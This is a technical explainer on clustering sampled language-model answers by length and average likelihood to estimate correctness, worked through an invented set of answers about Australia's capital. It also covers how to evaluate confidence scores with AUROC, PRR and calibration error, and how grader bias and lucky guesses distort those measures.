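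Raymaekers and Zamar tested six scaling options (no scaling, the SD, the range, the mean absolute deviation and two pooled measures) in 1,280 simulated settings with 100 data sets each. The pooled measures recovered the true groups best, especially when there were many useless features. The range came next overall, but it did badly when the useless features were evenly spread and was sensitive to outliers. They also ran k-means on Fisher's iris data, which has measurements of 150 flowers from three species, and scored its agreement with the true species, where 1 is perfect. K-means scored 0.89 with the pooled SD, 0.73 with no scaling, 0.72 with the range and 0.62 with the SD. All four iris measurements are in the same unit, and in such cases scaling by the ordinary SD can make the clustering worse.

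Scaling by a pooled SD gives more weight to any feature with visible groups, whether or not those groups relate to correctness. In the *U-Space* data, the second peak in trace length came from differences between models, and this scaling could give that peak extra weight. With only two features, it seems simpler to standardise, repeat the clustering with range scaling, and distrust any groups that change.

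### Equal weight and double counting

Standardising gives each feature the same total squared deviation, so length and average NLL contribute equally to the distances overall, though no principle requires this. In *Shape complexity in cluster analysis* (2022), k-means did better on the iris data when each standardised feature was multiplied by a further weight than with standardising alone or no scaling.

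The grouping in the invented set is sensitive to the weights. If squared differences in length count 1.3 times as much as those in average NLL, the short and long groups have the lower total again. Giving average NLL more weight instead would favor the "Canberra" group more strongly. Correctness labels could help in choosing the weights, but the procedure would then no longer be purely unsupervised, and the final test would need different questions.

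Adding overlapping features unintentionally changes the weights. If we record length in both tokens and characters, length counts about twice, because the two are almost the same feature. The total for the short and long groups rises from 9.67 to about 11.4, while the total for "Canberra" and the rest rises from 7.96 to about 15.8, so k-means groups the answers by length again.

Using total NLL, average NLL and length together has a similar effect, because total NLL is the product of the other two, which are enough on their own. In the invented set, total NLL has a correlation of 0.64 with length and 0.81 with average NLL. If we add it as a third standardised feature, separating "Canberra" from the rest is still the best split, but its lead over a split that groups E with the "Canberra" answers falls from 1.65 to about 0.16. E is a wrong answer with a high average NLL, but it is short, so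 its total NLL is similar to those of the correct answers.

Standardising also leaves correlations unchanged, so the correlation of 0.23 between length and average NLL remains. Removing it takes a separate step, such as residualising average NLL on length.

### Which algorithms need it

Any algorithm that compares raw distances across several features is affected by the features' scales. This includes k-means, K-medoids and the usual forms of hierarchical clustering. Scale doesn't matter with a single feature, and Raymaekers and Zamar prove that rescaling one feature leaves its k-means groups unchanged. Someone who clusters answers on average NLL alone can therefore skip rescaling.

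DBSCAN, which links points that lie within a chosen radius of each other, needs scaling just as much. On the raw values, no radius separates "Canberra" from the rest. A radius of 3 links the eight invented answers into four pairs (A with E, B with F, C with G and D with H), each joining a right answer to a wrong one, and a radius of 5 links all eight. After standardising, a radius of 1 separates "Canberra" exactly, if two points are enough to form a group. *The Gaia-ESO Survey* (2022), which looks for star clusters using the stars' chemical composition, reports a similar benefit with another density-based method. The abundance of iron varied much more than the other features, and standardising revealed smaller variations in density within each cluster.

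Gaussian mixtures with full covariance matrices are an exception. They describe each group as a bell-shaped cloud with its own mean μ, spread and tilt, and the covariance matrix Σ holds the spread and tilt. The distance from a point to a group's centre is

$$(x - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

If we change the unit of length, each group's mean μ and covariance matrix Σ change with it, and the Mahalanobis distance stays the same. The density of every group changes by the same factor, so each answer's probability of belonging to each group doesn't change. Mixtures that force every group to be spherical lose this invariance. The covariance matrix also accounts for the correlation between features.

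In practice, even full-covariance mixtures can depend on units in two ways. Many programs choose the starting groups with k-means, so a bad scale can lead to a poor starting point and a worse final fit. Programs also add a small constant to each variance to keep the calculation stable. In scikit-learn, a popular Python library, the default is 0.000001. That is negligible next to a variance of 46 for length in tokens, but if length were recorded in millions of tokens, the constant would be over 20,000 times the variance and length would have almost no effect on the clusters. Standardising first takes little computation and avoids both problems.

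## Grouping answers by likelihood and length

Once length and average NLL are on a common scale, an algorithm can sort the answers into groups. The two usual choices are k-means, which puts each answer in exactly one group, and a Gaussian mixture, which gives each answer a probability of belonging to each group.

### K-means on the eight answers

K-means needs the number of groups, *k*, in advance. With *k* = 2 it works like this:

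1. Pick two answers at random as the starting centres.
2. Put every answer in the group with the nearer centre, using the standardised features.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no answer changes group.

Suppose the clustering starts from B and H. A, C, D and E are nearer to B, while F and G are nearer to H. The centres then move to the group means, which are 11.6 tokens and 0.42 nats per token for the first group, and 18 tokens and 1.3 nats per token for the second. E, a short "Sydney" answer, is now slightly closer to the second centre (squared distance 3.13) than to the first (3.20), so it switches groups. The centres move to 13 tokens and 0.2 nats per token, and 15 tokens and 1.3 nats per token. No other answer switches, and the four "Canberra" answers form the low-NLL group.

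The result depends on the starting points. Starting from A and H, the algorithm ends with A, B, C and E in one group and D, F, G and H in the other. The total squared distance is 9.31, compared with 7.96 for the best split. Of the 28 possible starting pairs, 12 lead to the best split and the other 16 lead to six other groupings. If the program tries ten random starts and keeps the result with the lowest total, it will miss the best split about 0.4% of the time.

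### A Gaussian mixture

A two-component Gaussian mixture assumes that each answer comes from one of two bell-shaped clouds. Its density is

$$p(x) = \pi_1\, \mathcal{N}(x; \mu_1, \Sigma_1) + \pi_2\, \mathcal{N}(x; \mu_2, \Sigma_2)$$

where the weights π add up to 1. The probability that an answer *x* belongs to the first component is that component's share of the density:

$$P(1 \mid x) = \frac{\pi_1\, \mathcal{N}(x; \mu_1, \Sigma_1)}{\pi_1\, \mathcal{N}(x; \mu_1, \Sigma_1) + \pi_2\, \mathcal{N}(x; \mu_2, \Sigma_2)}$$

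The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm finds the weights, means and spreads. It starts from a guess, often the k-means groups, and computes the probability that each answer belongs to each component. It then recalculates each component's weight, mean and spread, counting each answer in proportion to that probability. It repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

If the two features are uncorrelated within each component, EM started from the best k-means split of answers A to H keeps the same two centres. Each component has standard deviations of 6.7 tokens and 0.07 nats, and every answer belongs to its own component with a probability above 0.999.

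This certainty comes mostly from the tiny sample. A new 14-token answer would belong to the low-NLL component with probability 0.99998 if its average NLL were 0.70, but only 0.00002 if it were 0.80. The fit estimates nine parameters from eight answers, so these figures are not reliable as probabilities.

A mixture can also collapse. B and C both have an average NLL of exactly 0.2, so a component containing only those two has no spread in that feature, and its density there can grow without limit. Scikit-learn adds a small constant to each variance, but the default value is too small to prevent the collapse. The collapsed fit still has a slightly higher log-likelihood than the sensible one (−11.1 against −11.7). Raising the constant to 0.01 fixes the problem in this case.

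Unequal spreads can cause a subtler error, in which the most certain answers are assigned to the high-NLL component. Suppose the low-NLL component has a mean of 0.2 and an SD of 0.05, the other has a mean of 1.3 and an SD of 0.5, and the weights are equal. Based on average NLL alone, an answer with an average NLL of 0, the most certain possible, has only a 9% chance of belonging to the low-NLL component, because the wider component has the higher density at both extremes. Giving both components the same spread prevents this.

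### From groups to a score

The simplest score is the share of answers in the low-NLL group, here 0.5, which is a single value for the whole question.

Scores for single answers can use distances or membership probabilities, and the table shows three versions. The last column subtracts the squared distance to the low-NLL centre from the squared distance to the other centre, so a high value means confidence.

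| Answer | City | Distance to low-NLL centre | Low-NLL membership | Difference of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Canberra | 1.34 | > 0.999 | 5.5 |
| B | Canberra | 0.44 | > 0.999 | 4.3 |
| C | Canberra | 0.44 | > 0.999 | 3.8 |
| D | Canberra | 1.34 | > 0.999 | 2.5 |
| E | Sydney | 2.24 | < 0.001 | −3.2 |
| F | Sydney | 1.81 | < 0.001 | −3.0 |
| G | Sydney | 2.29 | < 0.001 | −5.0 |
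| H | Melbourne | 2.56 | < 0.001 | −4.8 |

Plain distance to a centre is a poor choice because it penalises an answer for being unusual in any direction, including a good one. Answer A has the lowest average NLL, but it scores no better than D because it is unusually short.

The difference of squared distances ranks A first. With these two centres, it simplifies to −0.59 times the z-score of length minus 3.97 times the z-score of average NLL, so it ranks the answers in nearly the same order as average NLL alone. Clustering adds little beyond a cut-off between the groups and a small penalty for length. With a single feature and equal spreads, membership probability ranks answers in the same order as the feature, so the AUROC is also the same, apart from ties caused by rounding.

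### One question or a pool of questions

Clustering each question's answers separately hides the overall level of likelihood, as standardising within a question does. For the harder question, whose average NLLs are all 2 nats higher, k-means would still put half of the answers in the low-NLL group. If the centres were fixed at the values found for A to H, none of the harder question's answers would fall in that group.

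Scores can be compared across questions only if the cluster centres and the scale both come from a pool of many questions. Clustering within a single question makes more sense for deciding which of its answers should count in a vote, but it needs far more than eight answers.

Pooling answers from different questions can confound length with difficulty. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) sampled ten answers per question and found strong negative correlations between response length and accuracy. On MATH, a set of competition problems, incorrect responses averaged over 6,000 tokens and correct ones under 3,000. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that incorrect responses were longer for nearly all the models it tested, even well below the length limit, so truncation can't be the only cause. A "long" group in a pool may therefore consist largely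 of answers to hard questions. Such a group helps predict which questions the model will get wrong, but not which answer to a given question is best.

Likelihood and length can also conflict as signs of correctness. On GSM8K, longer solutions had a lower average NLL but were wrong more often. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) attributes the lower average NLL of long responses to their later tokens, which have higher log-probabilities than the early ones. In a pool of such responses, the low-NLL group could be the less accurate one.

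### Filtering votes with a mixture

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Believe Your Model*, fit a mixture distribution to the confidence scores of many reasoning traces for one question. Their method, DistriVoting, scores a trace by the negative average log-probability of the *k* most probable tokens at each position, usually over only the last step of the trace. Higher scores mean more confidence, because when one token gets nearly all the probability, the alternatives get very little.

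1. Sample 128 traces and fit a two-component mixture to their confidence values.
2. Keep the traces in the component with the higher mean.
3. Find the answer that the low-confidence traces favour, with the least confident ones counting most. Remove traces with that answer from the kept set, unless the kept set favours it too.
4. Refit the mixture and keep its high-confidence component.
5. Divide the confidence range into equal intervals, choose a winner in each, and take a weighted vote among the winners.

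The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on four mathematics contests and a set of graduate-level science questions. In the two middle rows, each trace's vote counts in proportion to its confidence.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.1 | 73.9 |
| Weighted vote, most confident half | 74.8 | 75.2 |
| Weighted vote, mixture's confident group | 76.6 | 75.8 |
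| DistriVoting | 77.0 | 76.0 |

Most of DistriVoting's lead over keeping a fixed half of the traces comes from the mixture, which adapts the cut-off to the question. For a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the best fixed share of traces to keep was 6% on one benchmark and 96% on another. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, replacing the fixed half with the mixture raised accuracy from 73.8% to 82.5% on one contest, but only from 68.6% to 69.6% on the science questions.

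The mixture classifies individual traces poorly. Its two groups matched the correct and incorrect labels for 60.5% of DeepSeek-R1-8B's traces, compared with 56.2% for k-means. Labelling every trace "correct" would have been more accurate than either, because 69.3% of the traces were correct. The filter still helps the vote because 77.6% of the traces it keeps are correct, even though it discards many correct ones. K-means hardly improved the vote, with an accuracy of 75.2% against 75.1% for the fixed half in the same comparison.

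The number of samples matters even more. With eight traces per question, weighted voting scored 73.18% with the mixture and 73.17% with the fixed half. The mixture led by 0.7 points with 16 traces and by 2.3 with 256. Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains with fewer traces to noise in distributions estimated from small samples. That noise would also be a problem when clustering the usual eight or ten answers to one question.

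### Deciding when to call a larger model

*Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture to divide work between a small and a large model. Its method, STEER, scores each reasoning step by averaging the highest raw score (before softmax) at each token. For mathematics, it averages only over tokens in mathematical expressions.

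At each step, STEER pools the scores from all the unfinished questions in a benchmark and fits a two-component mixture to them. If a step's probability of belonging to the confident component is at least a threshold γ, the small model writes the next step. Otherwise the large model does.

On three sets of mathematics problems, STEER averaged 44.9% accuracy with the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3, the same as the 12B model alone, and used 18% less computation. With the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Math, it averaged 39.3%, compared with 38.7% for the 7B model alone, and used 38% less computation. The 20% higher accuracy reported in the abstract for AIME, a mathematics contest, is a relative gain from 8.3% to 10.0%, or about two more questions out of 120.

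STEER did worse on planning, logic and questions that require combining several facts. It averaged 58.0% with Gemma, against 63.4% for the large model alone, and 45.5% with the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, against 54.0%. It saved about 30% of the computation in both cases. Lee and colleagues tried values of γ 0.1 apart and kept the one that performed best, as they did for the competing methods. A user who has to fix γ in advance would probably get somewhat worse results.

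Pooling questions makes the mixture easier to fit. Splitting the 500 problems of one benchmark into ten groups of 50, each with its own mixtures, lowered accuracy only from 85.8% to 83.9%. A live service that handles one question at a time would need a stored pool of questions.

### Clustering on both features

No established method seems to cluster sampled answers on likelihood and length together. DistriVoting and STEER each cluster on a single confidence feature and leave out length. Raveendran and colleagues form their groups from embeddings and use likelihood only to weight the answers afterwards. *VecCISC* (Petullo, George and colleagues, 2026) runs k-means on embeddings of the reasoning traces behind each answer, so that a second model has to check only one trace per group, which cut the number of checks by 35%.

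The two-feature version combines standardised features, a standard clustering algorithm, and the assumption that the low-NLL group is the reliable one. All three have been used before, but the combination still needs testing on the user's own model and questions.

### Is the low-NLL group the correct one?

The assumption has a precedent in work on mislabelled training data. *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026) fits a three-component mixture to the training loss of each medical image. It treats the lowest-loss component as correctly labelled, the highest as mislabelled and the middle one as difficult. This is reasonable because a neural network usually takes longer to fit a wrong label than a right one. There is no comparable reason to expect a language model to assign low probability to its own wrong answers.

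Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, provide a direct test. They sampled 16 traces per question from nine open models on six benchmarks, and computed each trace's confidence as the average probability of its least probable tenth of tokens. They then compared the confidence of correct and incorrect traces, pooled over all the questions in a benchmark. Three patterns appeared:

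- For DeepSeek-R1-7B on school mathematics (GSM8K), the two distributions were well separated.
- For Llama 3.1 8B on graduate-level science (GPQA), they nearly overlapped.
- For Qwen2.5-Math on simple word problems (SVAMP), they were inverted, so incorrect traces had higher confidence on average.

Confidence was inverted, meaning that correct traces had lower average confidence than incorrect ones, in 24 of the 54 combinations of model and benchmark. This happened on all six benchmarks for Phi-4 and Gemma 7B, but on none for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over the benchmarks, Gemma's accuracy fell from 24.7% on the most confident half of its traces to 15.1% on the most confident tenth, while DeepSeek-R1-7B's rose from 74.6% to 77.1%.

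This confidence score isn't average NLL, so the exact count might differ for average NLL. But *When are likely answers right?* (2026) uses log-probability itself and also finds that whether it correlates positively or negatively with correctness depends on the dataset. The correlation was higher where the model was more accurate. That fits Gemma, the least accurate of the nine models, but doesn't explain Phi-4, which was much more accurate.

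Repetition is one known cause of misleading confidence. Some of Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces contained a short, correct solution followed by thousands of characters of repeated text such as "I'll produce final answer". The repeated tokens are very easy to predict, so they raise the trace's average probability. Clustering by likelihood and length would probably put such traces in a long, low-NLL group, and anyone who read a few of them would notice the repetition.

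No clustering algorithm can detect inversion, because the groups look the same whichever one is correct. Detecting it requires graded answers. A few dozen questions may be enough to reveal a strong inversion, but not to distinguish a weak signal from no signal.

### Choosing the number of groups

K-means returns *k* groups even if the data contain no distinct groups. Splitting a single bell curve at its mean reduces the sum of squared deviations by 64%, which can look like a successful clustering. For a single round cloud of points in two features, the reduction is 32%. The best split of A to H gives a 50% reduction, but with so few points, chance alone can produce a large reduction.

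The silhouette is a common way to compare values of *k*. For each answer, *a* is its mean distance to the rest of its own group and *b* is its mean distance to the nearest other group:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Values near 1 indicate compact, well-separated groups. For answers A to H, the average is 0.38 when the "Canberra" answers form one group and the rest form another. Splitting each group by length as well gives four pairs (A and B, C and D, E and F, G and H) and raises the average to 0.45.

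The silhouette doesn't exist for a single group, so it can't test whether there are any groups at all. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) can, at least for mixtures. With *L* for the likelihood, *m* for the number of parameters and *n* for the number of answers, it is

$$\text{BIC} = -2 \ln L + m \ln n$$

A lower BIC is better. For the invented set, the BIC is 53.7 with one component, 42.1 with two and about 55 with the four pairs. Two groups are therefore best by the BIC, while four are best by the silhouette. The BIC is an approximation for large samples, so it is weak evidence here, and eight or ten answers are too few to determine the number of groups.

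To compare a k-means grouping with a single group, one can draw many artificial sets of the same size from one bell-shaped cloud, cluster each, and count how often the total squared distance falls by at least as much as it did in the real data. If this happens often, the groups could easily be due to chance.

Someone with graded questions can instead choose the *k* that performs best on them. Petullo and colleagues tried different values on held-out questions for each model and dataset. K-means gives different results from run to run, so they ran it ten times and reported both the best and the average accuracy.

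### Checking what the groups represent

To test whether the groups are stable, one can resample the data with replacement, cluster the new sample, and record how often each pair of answers stays together. If the data combine answers to several questions, whole questions should be resampled. Answers to the same question resemble each other, so resampling them individually would make the groups look more stable than they are. Changing the random seed is a weaker test, since an algorithm can find the same meaningless split every time.

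Even stable groups may only reflect the format of the answers, as when k-means separates bare city names from full sentences. A table counting the answers in each group by format, benchmark, model and whether they were truncated will usually show this. If one of those labels matches the groups almost perfectly, the clustering probably just reproduces that label.

Likelihood also can't replace grouping by meaning. Yang and colleagues found that the confidence distributions of the eight most common answers on a mathematics contest overlapped heavily, and that the average confidence of the top two differed by only 0.022.

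### A small classifier with labels

If graded answers are available, logistic regression is a simpler use of the same two features. With *z*<sub>ℓ</sub> and *z*<sub>v</sub> for the z-scores of length and average NLL, it estimates

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 z_\ell + w_2 z_v)}}$$

The k-means score of −0.59*z*<sub>ℓ</sub> − 3.97*z*<sub>v</sub> is also a weighted sum of the two features, but its weights come from the positions of the groups. Logistic regression learns its weights from correct and incorrect answers, so *w*₂ comes out positive if low NLL goes with errors. It has only three coefficients to estimate and doesn't require a choice of *k* or a random start.

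Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, trained logistic regression and a small neural network on four features based on token probabilities, such as the minimum and the average. They did not include length as a feature. They trained on 10% of the examples in HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and deliberately false texts. With the best choice of model to supply the probabilities, the neural network was 98% accurate on summaries and 95% on question answering.

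There is good reason to doubt those results. The classifier was 99% accurate on the summaries even when its probabilities came from a model that hadn't seen the source document, and 96% accurate on the answers when the model hadn't seen the question. Quevedo and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned a pattern in how the benchmark's creators generated the false texts. On a different set of plain true and false statements, their method did worse than the existing baseline. A classifier trained on labels can learn whether high or low values indicate a correct answer, but it can also learn quirks of one dataset.

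Newer work makes fuller use of labels. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses existing uncertainty scores as features and also accounts for the model's past performance on similar questions. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) samples eight answers per question and combines eight standardised likelihood summaries with a compressed version of the model's internal state.

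In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small network on the sequence of token confidences in each trace. They kept all traces from the same question in one data split so the network couldn't succeed by recognising a question. Correct and incorrect traces were much easier to tell apart in the network's representation than in the raw confidence values. This suggests the raw values contain useful information that distance-based clustering would largely miss.

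*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compared a trained confidence score with raw token log-probability, using a cut-off of 0.5 for both. The trained score accepted 76.1% of correct answers and 17.9% of incorrect ones, while log-probability accepted 87.1% of correct answers and 44.4% of incorrect ones. Part of this difference comes from applying the same cut-off to two different scales, since a stricter cut-off for log-probability would also have rejected more errors.

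Clustering is therefore mainly useful before any answers have been graded, to find unusual groups and decide which answers to read first. With a few hundred graded answers from varied questions, logistic regression on length and average NLL is the better default, and a clustering score should replace the regression only if it performs better on new questions.

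## How to test a confidence score against correctness

To find out whether a confidence score works, one needs graded questions that played no part in building it. Choosing the number of clusters, the weights or a threshold on the test questions would make the score look better than it is. A basic test runs like this:

1. Split the graded questions in two. Fit and tune everything on one part and keep the other for the test, with all the answers to a question in the same part.
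2. Generate one answer to each test question, usually the greedy one, plus any extra samples the score needs.
3. Grade each answer as correct or incorrect.
4. Compute the new score and some cheap baselines, such as length, average NLL and agreement.
5. Compare them all on ranking, on calibration and on a decision that someone would actually make with the score.

### AUROC on the eight answers

AUROC is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. Answers A to H include four correct and four incorrect answers, so there are 16 pairs. If lower average NLL is treated as higher confidence, the correct answer scores higher in all 16 pairs, and the AUROC is 1.0. If shorter answers are treated as more confident, A scores higher than all four incorrect answers, B higher than three, C higher than two and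 D higher than one, so the AUROC is 10/16, or 0.625.

If we swap the labels, so that the four "Canberra" answers count as wrong and the other four as correct, the AUROC of average NLL falls to 0, although the answers, their likelihoods and their clusters haven't changed. If only "Sydney" counts as correct, the AUROC is 0.10, because F has a lower average NLL than H, and E ties with H.

This example ranks answers to a single question. Most published tests take one answer to each of many questions and rank them all together, so a score can do well just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same value, so its AUROC on A to H is exactly 0.5, but it may still rank answers to different questions well. Someone who wants to pick the best of several answers to the same question should compute AUROC within each question and average the results.

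### The prediction-rejection ratio

The PRR, which Fadeeva and colleagues used to compare beam search with random sampling, comes in two versions. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, define it by imagining that a human takes over the most uncertain answers first and corrects them. The rejection curve shows how the error rate falls as the human takes over more answers. In random order it falls in a straight line, and in the perfect order all the wrong answers go first. The ratio is

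$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the score's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and the perfect curve}}$$

A negative value means that the score is higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

If the human takes over the eight answers from longest to shortest, the number of errors left goes 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0. The area between this curve and the random line is 2, compared with 8 for the perfect order, so the PRR of shortness is 2/8 = 0.25. With right-or-wrong labels, this version of PRR always equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it gives no information beyond AUROC.

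Newer papers often use the other version, which tracks the average quality of the remaining answers. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops after rejecting half of the answers, because rejecting more is rarely practical. *ReDAct* (2026), which studies when an AI agent should defer to a larger model, stops at the same point so that extreme rejection can't inflate the quality scores. On A to H, the accuracy of the remaining answers after one to four rejections is 57%, 50%, 60% and 50% with shortness, and 57%, 67%, 80% and 100% in the perfect order. Adding up the gains over 50% gives a PRR of about one sixth, not 0.25, so PRRs from different papers may not be comparable.

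The newer version is useful when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation, whereas AUROC needs a yes-or-no label. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) argues for PRR because many measures of selective answering improve when the model becomes more accurate, while PRR compares the confidence score with random and perfect rankings of the same answers.

### Calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. For *N* answers, with *n_b* of them in bin *b*:

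$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Matta and colleagues use a variant that averages the squared gaps and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight.

Suppose that each of the eight answers gets its cluster's share as its confidence, which is 0.5 for "Canberra", 0.375 for "Sydney" and 0.125 for "Melbourne". All the "Canberra" answers are correct and all the others are wrong, so the AUROC is 1.0. But calibration is poor, with an ECE of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.375 + 0.125 × 0.125, or about 0.41. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 instead produces a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Matta and colleagues use a constant score like this to argue that calibration alone is not enough. They also point out that calibration depends on the choice of questions. For example, on questions the model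 gets wrong, any confidence above zero is too high.

Average NLL isn't a probability, so its calibration error can't be measured until it is converted into one, for example by a logistic regression fitted on the tuning questions. The conversion may not carry over to another model. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals on the Gemma 3 models and applied it to the Olmo 3 models. Its AUROC was 0.837, not far below the 0.870 of a combination fitted on Olmo 3 itself, but its ECE was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for the Olmo 3 combination. A rule such as "accept anything above 0.8" therefore needs checking again for each new model, even if the score still ranks answers well.

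### When the grader and the score share a bias

All of these measures treat the grader's labels as correct. Many tests have used word-overlap graders such as ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer. Its F1 version combines recall (the share of the reference that appears in the answer) with precision (the share of the answer that appears in the reference). If the reference is the single word "Canberra", an answer of *n* words that contains it scores 2/(*n* + 1).

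Counting each token as a word, A scores 0.40, B 0.18, C 0.12 and D 0.09. With a pass mark of 0.3, only A counts as correct. The AUROC of shortness rises from 0.625 to 1.0, matching average NLL. Length looks like a perfect confidence signal here because the grading score also depends on length.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that this kind of shared bias distorts AUROC, while random grading errors do much less harm. Let *p* be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and *q* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Take one answer marked correct and one marked wrong:

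- With probability *pq*, both labels are right, and the score ranks the pair correctly with a probability equal to the true AUROC.
- With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), both labels are wrong, and that probability is 1 − AUROC.
- Otherwise both answers are really correct or both are really wrong, and it is one half.

This assumes that the grader's errors have nothing to do with the confidence score. Adding up the three cases and simplifying gives

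$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (p + q - 1)\left(\text{true AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If *p* and *q* are both 0.9 and the true AUROC is 0.80, the measured AUROC is 0.74. The factor *p* + *q* − 1 is the same for every confidence score, so the best score still ranks first as long as the factor is positive and there are enough questions.

The formula fails when something like length affects both the grader's errors and the score. The measured AUROC is too high if the grader tends to pass wrong answers that have high confidence, and too low if it tends to fail right answers that have high confidence. The distortion differs between scores, so it can change their ranking. Rare words could also cause this problem by raising a model's uncertainty and reducing the answer's overlap with the reference.

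To see how much this matters, Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four sets of questions, using four open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each model answered in one sentence. They graded the answers in seven ways, using three word-overlap measures, two measures that compare embeddings, and two judge models. One judge was AlignScore, a fairly small model trained to check factual consistency, and the other was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with a grading prompt.

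The ranking of the methods depended on the grader. Length baselines, which count an answer's tokens or characters, were competitive with uncertainty methods under the word-overlap and embedding graders but came last under the judge models.

To check the graders, the researchers had four people label each of 450 answers from one of the models. The judge models agreed best with the people, followed by ROUGE-L recall, which doesn't penalise long answers. But a model can pass on recall by listing several cities, as long as one of them is Canberra. Agreement for the other word-overlap and embedding graders depended heavily on the pass mark, and the best pass mark varied between tasks.

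*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows how much picking a convenient grader can improve a method's ranking. The table shows how often four of the paper's 14 methods ranked in the top three, first with the average of several judge models and then with whichever grader suited the method best.

| Method | Average of judges | Most favourable grader |
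|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 |

Even with the averaged judges, answer length reached the top three more often than perplexity did. This differs from the result of Santilli and colleagues, and suggests that length does help predict correctness on some sets of questions. A good grader is needed to distinguish this effect from a grading artefact.

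### Limits of judge models

Judge models grade answers better than word overlap does, but their verdicts vary with the prompt, the choice of judge and even the random draw. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, measured performance could have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, as large as many of the differences between methods. Computing the AUROC separately with four different judges and averaging the results roughly halved that standard deviation, and using more than about ten judges reduced it little further.

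A judge can also share a bias with the confidence score. Santilli and colleagues warn that this is likely if the same model both grades the answers and helps to compute the score. For instance, a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital may give "Sydney" high confidence and then grade it as correct.

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language models. They found that 61 used automatic grading, and only 14 of those compared the grader with human judgement.

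Ilia and Aziz then tested seven confidence scores on 300 questions and four small models, using human labels as the standard. Grading errors lowered the AUROC of the best scores most. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 under human labels, but even the better automatic graders lowered it by 0.11 on average. They lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy, which ranked fourth, by only 0.03 from 0.76. Part of this difference is expected, because random errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5 and so lower the highest ones most. The ranking also changed. For Qwen2.5 7B on trivia, the score that ranked first under human labels ranked sixth on average under graders of middling accuracy. With about 100 answers for each combination, some of the change in ranking could be chance.

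A grader's overall accuracy only roughly predicted whether its labels would rank the confidence scores correctly. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking the grader within the test by labeling a sample of answers by hand, computing each score's AUROC with the hand labels and with the grader's labels, and seeing whether both rank the scores in the same order.

Where possible, it's better to use tasks that need no judge, such as sums with a numerical answer or programs that must pass a set of tests.

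### The guessing ceiling

Multiple-choice questions are also easy to grade, but they limit how high AUROC can go, because a model can pick the right option by luck. Althoubi derives the limit for a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random. Let *a* be its accuracy, *c* the chance of guessing right and *K* the share of questions it knows. Then

$$a = K + (1 - K)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad K = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

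Of the correct answers, a share *K*/*a* comes from knowledge and the rest, (1 − *K*)*c*/*a*, from luck. The best possible signal ranks every known answer above every wrong one. But a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one, so the signal gets those pairs right only half the time:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{(1 - K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, so *c* is 0.25. This gives *K* = 0.181, so 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and the ceiling is 0.735. The AUROC of agreement was 0.605, which looks less poor against this ceiling than against a maximum of 1. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the same model had an accuracy of 0.733, and lucky guesses hardly lowered the ceiling, which was 0.980.

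Agreement stayed below the ceiling in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark that Althoubi tested. He argues that partial knowledge can only lower the true limit. For example, a model that can rule out exactly two of the four options on every question gets half the questions right. No signal could do better than 0.5 for that model, although the formula gives a ceiling of 0.83.

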